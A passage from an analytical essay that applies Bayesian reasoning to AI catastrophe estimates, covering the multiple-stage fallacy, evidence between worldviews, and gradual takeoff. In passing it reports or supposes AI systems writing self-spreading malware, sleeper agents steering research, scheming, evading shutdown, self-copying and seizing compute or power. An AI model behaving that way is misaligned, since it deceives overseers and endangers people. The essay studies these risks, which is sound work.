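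Pessimists can raise the multi-stage fallacy here, as Soares did against Carlsmith. Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is an August 2015 forecast by the polling analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage about a 50 percent chance, which made the nomination about 2 percent likely. When Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had got through four stages, and prediction markets put his chance of getting through the other two at 74 percent, compared with the 25 percent implied by Silver's method. Silver later admitted that he had "basically got the Republican race wrong" (Business Insider, *NATE SILVER*).

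An event with a 2 percent chance sometimes happens, so Trump's win alone is weak evidence against Silver's method. The gap between 25 and 74 percent is stronger evidence, because it suggests that Silver had not worked out what the later stages would look like if Trump won the earlier ones.

Yudkowsky divides the fallacy into three mistakes. First, people multiply probabilities without assuming, at each stage, that the earlier stages have already happened. Even those who know they should assume this tend to adjust too little, because an imagined surprise changes their minds less than a real one. Second, people forget that an outcome can come about in other ways, so some of the listed stages may be unnecessary. Third, they express modest doubt about every stage, the habit Soares described, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

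The first mistake can be very large. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Trump is an exceptionally good campaigner. If he is, he has a 95 percent chance of getting through each of the six stages, and otherwise he has a 40 percent chance. Before the race, his chance of getting through any particular stage is 51 percent. Multiplying the 51 percent chances for all six stages gives less than 2 percent, but his chance of getting through all six is 15 percent, because a candidate who survives the early stages is probably an exceptionally good campaigner.

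Carlsmith answered Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* by making whatever connects the stages a separate premise. For Trump, that means asking directly whether he is a very effective campaigner. But Carlsmith also thinks that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a former participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting contest, who recalled that the best forecasters used stages all the time and were accurate. Other commenters complained that the name “multiple-stage fallacy” lets people dismiss an argument without finding an error in it.

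Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it. In the passage that Harms quotes, he said he had explicitly assumed that the other safeguards had failed. He thought a Trump who had won the first three stages would very probably have won them all. But even if AI systems were misaligned and there were no warning shots, he thought it far from guaranteed that everyone would die. He added that people often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply.

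Harms thinks it is not enough to say in principle that each stage assumes the earlier ones failed, and he shows where the same reason for hope is counted twice. One reason for optimism at the third stage is that developers can steer an AI's drives with reinforcement learning (training it by rewarding good behaviour), but that stage already assumes such training failed. Reading an AI's written reasoning for signs of scheming also appears at both alignment stages. And if catching an AI scheming leads people to stop building it, that success belongs to the first or fourth stage.

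Harms suggests merging the two alignment stages, which gives alignment a 91 percent chance of success. The merger doesn't change the 2.6 percent, since the chance that alignment fails is still 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. It is useful because someone who was comfortable writing 70 percent twice now has to decide whether they believe 91 percent.

Harms has two other complaints, which match the rest of Yudkowsky's list. First, the five stages leave out some ways catastrophe can happen. A single rogue AI might be enough even if nearly all the others are aligned, and people might gradually lose control to AI competitors without any attempted takeover. Second, he objects to taking an "outside view" of each step, which means judging it by general scepticism instead of its details. He imagines someone who asks whether humanity will survive superhuman AI in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century, and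 who thinks 99 percent sounds reasonable for each year. They end up with a 63 percent chance that AI kills everyone.

Harms uses the same device himself. He writes that for the fourth stage to save humanity, an AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join forces, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Quoting his opponent's line, he observes that five steps at 80 percent each come to about one in three. He is partly joking, but these steps are surely related too, since a world that notices the danger and unites against it is more likely than most to keep a ban in place.

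Even if Harms is right about both stages, the result is far below 95 percent. If alignment gets a single 70 percent chance instead of two, the probability of catastrophe rises from 2.6 to 8.6 percent. If the chance of a successful shutdown also falls from 60 to 33 percent, it rises to 14.5 percent. Removing the double counting makes the estimate more than five times as high, but near-certainty of catastrophe would still require far more pessimism about the individual stages. Harms would probably agree, since he criticises Bentham's Bulldog for being too sure of survival and thinks that nobody should become as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares from reading their book alone.

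### A list of things that must go right

The same trick can make survival look impossible. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, lists about fifteen things that have to go right. Some concern the state of the world. There has to be a way to use early AI to prevent later disasters, a leading developer has to know it and have time to carry it out safely, and governments must not get in the way. Others concern alignment researchers, who have to foresee every lethal problem and solve much of it before they have a real superhuman system to study. The rest concern the developer's staff, who must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure and must not split up or leak what they know.

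If these were fifteen independent conditions with a 90 percent chance each, humanity's chance of survival would be 21 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 3.5 percent. Yet someone could choose 80 or 90 percent for each condition because it feels modest, without having a view on the total.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes a related error, in which people add up many routes to the same outcome and slightly overestimate the chance of each. Ten separate routes to catastrophe with a true chance of 3 percent each come to 30 percent, but a person who rates each at 6 percent gets 60 percent. People seldom do the addition. They just call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of many routes would be enough, which hides the overestimate. Someone who lists ten routes to survival can make the same mistake.

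In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares advises writing both outcomes as lists of requirements and then trying to reconcile them. In his example, survival requires at least twenty years to prepare, fairly easy alignment and a competent research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, the chance of survival is 22.5 percent. Carlsmith answered that this result depends mostly on the claim that humanity needs all three, which he would not fully accept. If having all three guarantees survival, but humanity still has a 20 percent chance if any is missing, the total is 38 percent.

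Soares's 2022 estimate already allows for correlated items, other escape routes and errors in his whole picture. It stays above 90 percent because he thinks humanity's incompetence underlies most of the items. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he recalls that the US government responded to COVID by banning private tests and confiscating protective equipment that states had bought. He also thinks that most alignment researchers are not really trying to solve the lethal problems. He writes that his argument could fail only if humanity rapidly became much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

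Because the conditions for survival share a single cause, Soares's estimate does not depend on multiplying ever more of them. Suppose humanity has an 8 percent chance of proving competent, and its chance of survival is 80 percent if it does and 2 percent if it does not. The overall chance of survival is then 8.2 percent. Soares could add a hundred more conditions without bringing it below the 6.4 percent that comes from the competent case. That is consistent with a chance of doom "over 90 percent", but near-certainty allows at most a 5 percent chance of survival.

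### What incompetence can and cannot explain

Human incompetence counts more heavily against some hopeful worldviews than others. It is a direct reason to give useful warning shots a low weight, because a warning is useful only if people respond well to it. It has less effect on the weight of gradual takeoff, because the speed of progress depends largely on the technology. Incompetent people could waste the extra time without making takeoff any faster, so their incompetence mainly raises the risk of catastrophe within that worldview.

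Humanity's incompetence has the least bearing on whether alignment is easy. Carlsmith told Soares that the difficulty of alignment seems mostly unrelated to how well civilisation responds to the problem, and that is hard to dispute. If ordinary training happens to produce AI systems that do what their developers want, it will do so for careless developers too, though they might still fail in other ways. Suppose that humanity is certainly incompetent, that careless developers ruin half of the futures in which alignment is easy, and that nobody survives in any other future. For doom to be at least 95 percent likely, the probability that alignment is easy must still be at most 10 percent. A government's mistakes with COVID tests don't support a probability that low, though Soares has other reasons to think alignment is hard.

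His list also takes much of the pessimistic worldview for granted. Soares says that it assumes a real alignment problem that people have to solve under time pressure. A commenter, titotal, objected that it also assumes, without saying so, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is probably easy to beat. He pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go against itself for about 72 hours and surpassed what humans had learned about the game in 2,500 years. That is a reason to accept the premise, but Go has fixed rules, and a rogue AI would have to act in a world that is harder to simulate.

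So the list is mostly an argument that the risk is very high if the pessimistic worldview is right, and it offers much less evidence about how likely that worldview is to be right. Soares acknowledges "some chance that this whole model is way off-base" but doesn't give that chance a separate number.

Carlsmith suggested that the pessimistic answers might also be connected because Yudkowsky may be "right about stuff". If he turned out to be right about how training shapes an AI's goals, it would be reasonable to trust him more about takeoff and how governments behave. This correlation supports giving more weight to the combination of pessimistic answers, but only up to a point. Suppose a person is 80 percent confident of the pessimistic answer to each of four questions. The probability that all four answers are pessimistic is 41 percent if they are independent and 80 percent if they are perfectly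 correlated. It cannot exceed 80 percent, because a combination of answers cannot be more likely than any one of them. To get from there to near-certainty, a pessimist needs either stronger evidence on the individual questions or a reason to expect catastrophe even when some of the answers are hopeful.

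## How evidence should move the weights

Evidence changes a worldview's weight only if the worldview made that evidence more or less likely than its rivals did. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, and it is simplest in terms of odds (the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false):

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the worldview is right, divided by its probability if the worldview is wrong.

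Suppose a hopeful worldview starts with a weight of 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. An observation that is four times as likely if the worldview is right as if it is wrong raises the odds to 4 to 9, which is a weight of about 31 percent. An observation that is only 1.2 times as likely raises the weight to about 12 percent. Even a startling observation barely changes the weights if it was about equally unlikely on every worldview.

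With several worldviews, a person multiplies each weight by the probability of the observation under that worldview, then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the earlier example, three hopeful worldviews each had a weight of 5 percent. Suppose an AI system passes a demanding honesty test, and the chance of passing was 90 percent if alignment is easier than feared and 50 percent otherwise. The weight on easier alignment rises from 5 to 8.7 percent, and the overall risk falls from 89.9 to 87 percent.

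### Whether the evidence so far can separate the worldviews

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that almost nothing people can observe before the decisive moment has a likelihood ratio far from 1. Its author calls a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific approach arrives at nearly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical because observations of orbits bear directly on it. But the history of AI so far fits a worldview that ends in disaster about as well as one that ends happily, and another year without a catastrophe would fit both, so the updated weights depend almost entirely on the starting weights.

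Some writers also object to counting survival as evidence because nobody would be around to observe extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this selection effect does not bias estimates based on the historical record. The dispute hardly matters here because both worldviews predicted that humanity would survive until now.

The essay argues that averaging over many worldviews, including moderate ones, need not reduce the influence of the starting weights. In the formal theory it uses, a hypothesis's starting weight halves with each extra bit in the computer program needed to state it. But the program's length depends on the programming language. Similarly, a person whose basic concepts include misaligned goals can state a story of doom briefly but needs many more words for one in which institutions keep AI safe. Someone with other basic concepts may find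 the safe story shorter.

Suppose each person's preferred group of stories is five bits shorter in that person's language, which makes it 32 times as likely at the start. If the risk is 99 percent in the dangerous group and 10 percent in the safe one, the person who prefers the dangerous group gets an average of 96 percent and the other gets 13 percent, though both have averaged correctly. The essay accepts that the number of extra bits needed to translate between the two languages limits the gap, but calls this number "massive" without estimating it. Real people don't choose their starting weights by counting bits, as the essay acknowledges, but the arithmetic is the same wherever the weights come from, and averaging can't correct them.

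More evidence may not bring people's risk estimates closer together. In the essay's example, an AI system finds a large number of unknown security flaws. One person concludes that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it and raises their estimate of the risk. Another expects the shock to prompt regulators to act and lowers theirs. People may never agree if most observations widen the gap like this, and agreement can be slow even if most narrow it. On the essay's assumptions, two people who are ten equal steps apart need 50 observations on average to reach agreement if 40 percent of them widen the gap, and 500 if 49 percent do.

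That example is less discouraging than it looks, because it combines two questions: whether AI finds flaws faster than people can control it, and whether governments respond. We should learn the answer to the second over the following months. If governments do nothing, the person who lowered their estimate ought to raise it again.

### The objection from everyday evidence

A commenter on the essay imagined a planet that no meteor had ever hit, whose inhabitants see one the size of the Moon approaching. They could use physics and geology to work out what would happen. The commenter argued that disagreements about AI doom similarly rest on different beliefs about algorithms, economics and politics, and that the everyday world contains a huge amount of evidence about all of these.

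The author replied that the inhabitants already agree on how meteors work, whereas people disagree about how AI would lead to disaster or safety. The author granted that some worldviews predict some developments better than others, but said that successful worldviews are modular, so people can replace a part that predicts badly. Once two worldviews predict the observed history equally well, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and that history doesn't change their relative weights, however much data it contains.

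This is true of the two worldviews that remain after the repairs, but it leaves out how much weight a worldview should lose when it has to be repaired. Suppose a person gives pessimism 80 percent and hope 20 percent. The weight on pessimism is split between a version that gave some development a 20 percent chance, which has 60 percent, and a version that gave it an 80 percent chance, which has 20 percent. Hope also gave it an 80 percent chance. When the development occurs, pessimism should fall to about 64 percent and hope should rise to about 36. The surviving version of pessimism predicted the development as well as hope did, but pessimism as a whole loses weight because most of its weight was on the version that considered the development unlikely. Someone who moves all of the failed version's weight to the surviving one will keep pessimism at 80 percent and wrongly believe that the evidence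 was neutral.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of roughly this. They say the two did not predict that AI with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly, and then maintained that their theory had always been compatible with that outcome. Pessimists deny that they ever predicted the opposite. What the pessimists wrote beforehand matters because it shows how they divided their weight between the versions.

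The essay's appendix defines cases where evidence fails to discriminate as those where the likelihood ratios stay near 1, and proves what follows from that. The mathematics cannot establish whether AI is such a case, so the ratios for AI have to be judged one observation at a time.

### Good and bad behaviour by AI systems

In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that deeply wants to help with one whose strange drives merely coincide with helpfulness under normal conditions. Both would act helpfully in a typical case. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, everyday good behaviour is little evidence against pessimism and no evidence for it. A pessimist who expected AI to behave well until a late stage needn't become less confident when it does, but still needs some other reason to be confident.

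Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, object that the same reasoning would cast suspicion on anyone. In their example, a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be generous or planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence nobody takes the second idea seriously. But a poisoner would bring cookies too. People dismiss the idea because they know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, not because of the cookies. Nobody has such experience with superhuman AI, so the example mostly shows how much depends on the starting weight.

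Yudkowsky and Soares think unusual cases are more informative. Their examples include an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that tried to write self-spreading malicious software, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. They say such cases fit their theory of alien drives and not the theory that it is easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare, and more human than alien. A hopeful worldview on which AI systems have many faults that developers find and correct also predicts such cases. The same incident can therefore be strong evidence against one hopeful worldview and almost no evidence against another.

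The ratio also depends on how hard people looked for the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Claude appears so often in reports of bad behaviour in laboratory tests because Anthropic runs the relevant tests. If thousands of people try to provoke an AI into misbehaving, someone will probably succeed whichever worldview is correct, so the proportion of attempts that succeed is more informative than a few shocking examples.

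MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* treats failures as evidence of poor control, but says friendly personas do not suggest underlying friendliness. Bayes' rule allows some of this asymmetry. Suppose a hopeful worldview has a weight of 20 percent, and a planned test has a 20 percent chance of finding serious misbehaviour if that worldview is right and a 40 percent chance if pessimism is right. The hopeful worldview's weight falls to 11 percent if the test finds misbehaviour and rises to 25 percent if it finds none. Both results have to move the weight, but the bad one moves it further because it is less expected.

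Before the test, the bad result has a 36 percent chance and the good one 64 percent. The average of the two later weights, using those chances, is 20 percent, the same as the current weight. The average always matches the current weight for someone who follows Bayes' rule. A person who would drop to 11 percent after a bad result but stay at 20 after a good one expects to end up at about 17 on average, not 20, so their numbers are inconsistent.

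### What it takes to push hope close to zero

Anyone who says the evidence has nearly ruled out hopeful worldviews should be able to state the observations, their likelihood ratios and the prior weights. The table shows how strongly the evidence as a whole must favour a pessimistic worldview over a hopeful one in which the risk is 20 percent. The pessimistic worldview's risk is 99 percent in the middle column and 100 percent in the last.

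| Starting weight on the hopeful worldview | Ratio needed for 95% overall | Ratio needed for 99.5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19 | 159 |
| 20% | 4.7 | 40 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 18 |

Someone who starts with 10 percent weight on a hopeful worldview needs only modest evidence to become nearly certain of doom, but their certainty comes mostly from that starting weight. Someone who starts at 50 percent needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 19, or about sixteen independent observations with a ratio of 1.2 each. Extreme optimists need strong evidence too. Moving from even odds to the limit implied by LeCun's estimate takes a ratio of about 2,000 against the worldview with a 20 percent risk.

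Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the observations are independent under each worldview. A 2022 forecasting tournament shows how large the error can be when they aren't. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts assigned an average probability of 24.6 percent to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests, assigned it 9.7 percent. The experts' probabilities were 2.2 to 3.7 times as high on the individual benchmarks, and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. But the four results, like the stages of Trump's campaign, probably share a cause, which is that AI in general improved faster than most people expected, so the true combined ratio could be far below 65.

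The tournament also did not show whose view of doom to trust, because the institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risk. Fast progress on benchmarks is evidence about how fast AI improves, but it is much less direct evidence about whether people can align AI.

Harms says that his own pessimism, and that of Yudkowsky and Soares, comes from years of searching for solutions without success. How far this failure should move the weights depends on how much more likely it is if alignment is very hard than if it is easier. Suppose the search had a 95 percent chance of failing if alignment is very hard, and a 60 percent chance if it is easier but researchers need more advanced AI systems to study. A 20 percent weight on the easier case then falls to 14 percent. If the search had only a 10 percent chance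 of failing in the easier case, the weight would fall to under 3 percent. Pessimists who rely on this evidence need to explain why researchers would probably have found a solution by now if alignment were easier.

People who are nearly certain of doom can also argue from theory that hopeful worldviews deserved little weight from the start. A good argument is a legitimate reason for a low starting weight. Soares uses a comparison with Magnus Carlsen to make the fair point that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it. But people are sure that Carlsen will win because they have seen the results of many games.

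### Predictions made in advance

Some people on both sides have tried to identify what they could observe that would change their minds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks in 2023 looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would move their estimates most. The worried group's median estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. One of the best questions was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of participants whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart, the answer would narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points on average.

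That supports the essay's claim that evidence will not soon bring the two sides together, but individuals could name observations that would move them a lot. To illustrate how informative some questions were, the institute describes a worried participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent and an event with a 20 percent chance of happening. If the event happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 percent. The implied likelihood ratios are about 5 in favour of survival if it happens and 1.3 in favour of catastrophe if it doesn't. These ratios compare catastrophe with survival, not two worldviews, but the arithmetic is the same. However, the two groups tended to choose different questions. The worried participants cared most about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking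 power.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* recommends that rivals agree beforehand on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources. They must also agree on which way each event would move their estimates, or those estimates could end up further apart, as with the security flaws.

A useful record states the observation, the date by which it should happen and who will judge whether it has. It also gives the observation's probability under each worldview, and the weights that would follow if it happens and if it does not. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* describes a similar method that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered, in which opponents agree on what evidence would settle their dispute, collect it together and publish the results whoever turns out to be right. The method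 does not always change minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers who had tried it reported whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 percent said there was a change, 24 percent said there was none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

Without such a record, people can easily choose a likelihood ratio after seeing the result, or revise a worldview after a failed prediction without lowering its weight. One test is to ask a pessimist which result in the next two years would raise their weight on a hopeful worldview, and by how much. If no result would raise it, then by Bayes' rule no result can lower it either, and the pessimist cannot count the next alarming incident as evidence for doom.

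## Weighing gradual takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from AI about as capable as people to AI far beyond them. On the gradual takeoff worldview, this passage runs through many intermediate systems, and people have time to respond along the way. Arguments about it often run together three claims:

- Progress is steady, so each new system is only somewhat better than the last.
- The middle period is long. This is the time when AI systems can do valuable safety research but could not defeat humanity if they tried.
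- Capability is widely spread, so no company, country or AI system is far ahead of all the others.

Any of these can be true without the rest. Steady progress could still cross the middle period in six months, or a single company with no rivals could take ten years to cross it. The worldview requires steady progress and a long middle period. It does not strictly require capabilities to be widely spread, though some of the moderates' hopes depend on that.

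Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, proposed a well-known definition of slow takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*: world economic output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even this slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in history. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because many people are trying to build useful AI, and somebody usually builds and sells a worse version of an invention before anyone builds a good one.

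### Why the middle period could help

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), Alexander sets out a moderate case in which AI is as clever as the greatest human scientists in the 2030s and able to kill everyone in the 2040s. He gives several reasons why people could get useful work out of the systems in between. These systems might have no goals of their own, or goals that match ours under the conditions they were trained for. If their goals conflict with ours, humans might still be strong enough to bargain with them or coerce them.

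Such systems could build defences, as well as work on alignment and fail in ways that teach engineers something. In Alexander's example, AI systems warn that someone could turn a certain virus into a superweapon, and millions of them develop vaccines. By the time an AI is both able and willing to use the virus, it no longer works as a weapon.

These hopes depend on different conditions. Alignment research needs a long enough middle period and AI systems that people can trust or check. Vaccines also need factories and clinics, which take time to build however clever the designers are. Defenders must be nearly as capable as the attacker, which is likely only if capability is widely spread.

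If the helpful systems are sleeper agents, the same plan goes badly wrong. Alexander compares using them for defence to staffing an anti-Soviet military unit with Soviet spies, and says they could quietly steer AI research towards the system that kills everyone. But he thinks people could check some of their work. For example, if an AI proposes a method for reading other systems' internal workings, people can see whether it works on many test systems.

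### Sudden jumps

Pessimists can reply that the middle period may barely exist. In a late 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution, in which brains not very different from a chimpanzee's produced a technological civilisation in very little evolutionary time. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI companies optimise directly for whatever is useful and should therefore find the large gains step by step.

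Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Christiano gave about 8 percent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about 2, but it is weak evidence for jumps. Google DeepMind's systems had missed gold by one point the year before, so progress was faster than Christiano expected but not sudden.

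### Catastrophe without a jump

The other reply is that a gradual path can also end in catastrophe. In *More Was Possible*, a critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier denies that this possibility makes catastrophe nearly certain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one real attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that this makes failure nearly inevitable only if today's systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything, and that continuous progress would give people more than one try. She also notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

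Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that takeoff speed is not essential to the book's case. The book's fictional scenario deliberately uses AI systems that cannot improve themselves much until after they have disempowered humanity. He compares a superintelligence to an asteroid detected too late for a second attempt at deflecting it. People have learned a lot from earlier spaceflight, but a miss still kills everyone. He argues that a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt is useful practice, but gives nobody experience with an AI that could succeed. He adds that weak systems may have nothing to gain from scheming, so the first dangerous system could also be the first to scheme seriously.

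Harms is right that gradual progress does not remove the last, irreversible test. But he grants that long practice would probably improve people's alignment skills, and an asteroid mission with ten years of rehearsals is more likely to succeed than one with none. So the book's case for danger can hold even if takeoff is gradual, but confidence in catastrophe should drop by however much the practice helps.

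A gradual takeoff could also end without any decisive test. Christiano, one of the main defenders of gradual takeoff, described two ways this could happen in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In one, AI systems become very good at pursuing what people can measure, such as profits or approval, but much worse at pursuing what people actually want. Society hands over more and more decisions and gradually loses the ability to change course. In the other, influence-seeking AI systems spread through the economy and behave well until some crisis makes many of them fail at once. Having many AI systems spread widely gives little protection in either story, and competition between them may make both more likely. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms recommends Christiano's essay to readers who find Yudkowsky's version of doom hard to accept.

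### How much AI research sped up in 2026

Until recently, people had to argue about takeoff mostly from history and theory. In 2026, they got measurements of only some of the relevant factors.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's AI systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' systems gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

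Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The index also covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than most real research.

Anthropic estimated that its AI system Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own AI systems, and it doesn't show whether Claude made the work faster.

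Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if METR is right, AI must be speeding up individual researchers by far more than a factor of two. This is because progress also depends on computing power for training AI systems and running experiments, which AI labour doesn't directly multiply, and because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, estimates that researchers now do about ten days' work in a day. If the acceleration compounds, she thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

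*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) raises a good objection to reading the acceleration as AI speeding itself up. It argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that growth brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent. This matters for takeoff because building more chips and power plants takes longer than copying a program.

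After METR's report appeared, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made the other objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but this happened in 2024, when the company introduced systems trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress may have doubled in speed in late 2025 because it got the same gain later. If so, each company has had a single speed-up, and there is less reason to expect another soon. The same history is mildly good news about spread, since Anthropic caught up with a rival that had been ahead.

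The most dramatic figure is for OpenAI's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's systems since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

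This does not mean that AI became seven times as capable or that its abilities are growing seven times as fast. Loss does not reflect the later training that teaches a system to solve problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indices show no break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss.

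The steep part of the line may also partly reflect OpenAI catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should drop once OpenAI has caught up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little in loss, which fits this explanation. He also reports Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

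Together, the measurements suggest faster progress but not a jump. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a threefold acceleration by 2029 a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is already about twofold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July systems was low. AI that substantially helps with research but cannot overwhelm humanity therefore seems to exist already, though it is uncertain how long this stage will last.

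### Steady progress that is too fast to use

Progress can be continuous and still leave people almost no time to react. Suppose the middle period covers six years of progress at the old pace. At twice that pace, it lasts three years. But suppose the pace starts at twice the old one and rises smoothly, doubling with every two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth then takes about nine months, the next about four and the last about two, so the whole period is over in 15 months. On the same assumption, any amount of further progress would fit within about 17 months of the start, even though the pace never jumps. Limits on chips, energy or ideas would slow this acceleration at some point, but perhaps too late to give people much more time.

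According to overfeed.news' summary of OpenAI's figures (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), a system with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would take more than three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old rate and about five months at the recent one.

Whether the pace will keep rising is much less clear than whether it has risen. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Davidson argues that a doubling without more computing power would rule out the view that computing power already limits everything, but that computing power could still become the limit later. Tadepalli would presumably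 question even the first point, since he thinks computing power did grow. Davidson adds that even without compounding, full automation would make progress two to three times faster, and that "we can't handle that".

Moderates have a good answer to part of this. If AI doubles the pace of both AI progress and alignment research, the middle period is half as long but contains just as much alignment research. If it doubles the pace of AI progress and triples the pace of alignment research, the shorter period contains one and a half times as much.

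But there are reasons to expect the opposite. The measured gains are on tasks with clear answers, but it is often unclear whether an alignment method has worked, especially if the AI that proposed it might be a sleeper agent. Legislatures, treaty negotiations and vaccine factories will not run ten times faster just because researchers do. A middle period of 15 months might be long enough for some technical work but far too short for governments to act, so optimists who expect such a period should not count on both technical progress and government action.

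### The weights and risks each side can defend

The estimated risk of catastrophe under gradual takeoff should assume that alignment is hard, because futures in which it is easy belong to another worldview. As a rough judgement, a pessimist can defend a weight of 10 to 30 percent on gradual takeoff and an 80 to 95 percent risk of catastrophe if it happens. A moderate can defend a weight of 30 to 70 percent and a risk of 30 to 60 percent.

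The weights differ mainly because the two sides can read the 2026 evidence differently. Someone who previously gave gradual takeoff even odds, and thinks this evidence is twice as likely if the middle period is short, should now give it a weight of about 33 percent. Someone who attributes most of the acceleration to one-off gains has little reason to change their weight. A pessimist would need strong evidence of compounding or of a coming jump to go below 10 percent, and a speed-up somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times at one company isn't strong evidence of either.

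The table gives the overall probability of catastrophe, assuming the risk in every other future is 99 percent. Most moderates would put that risk lower, but keeping it fixed isolates the effect of this worldview.

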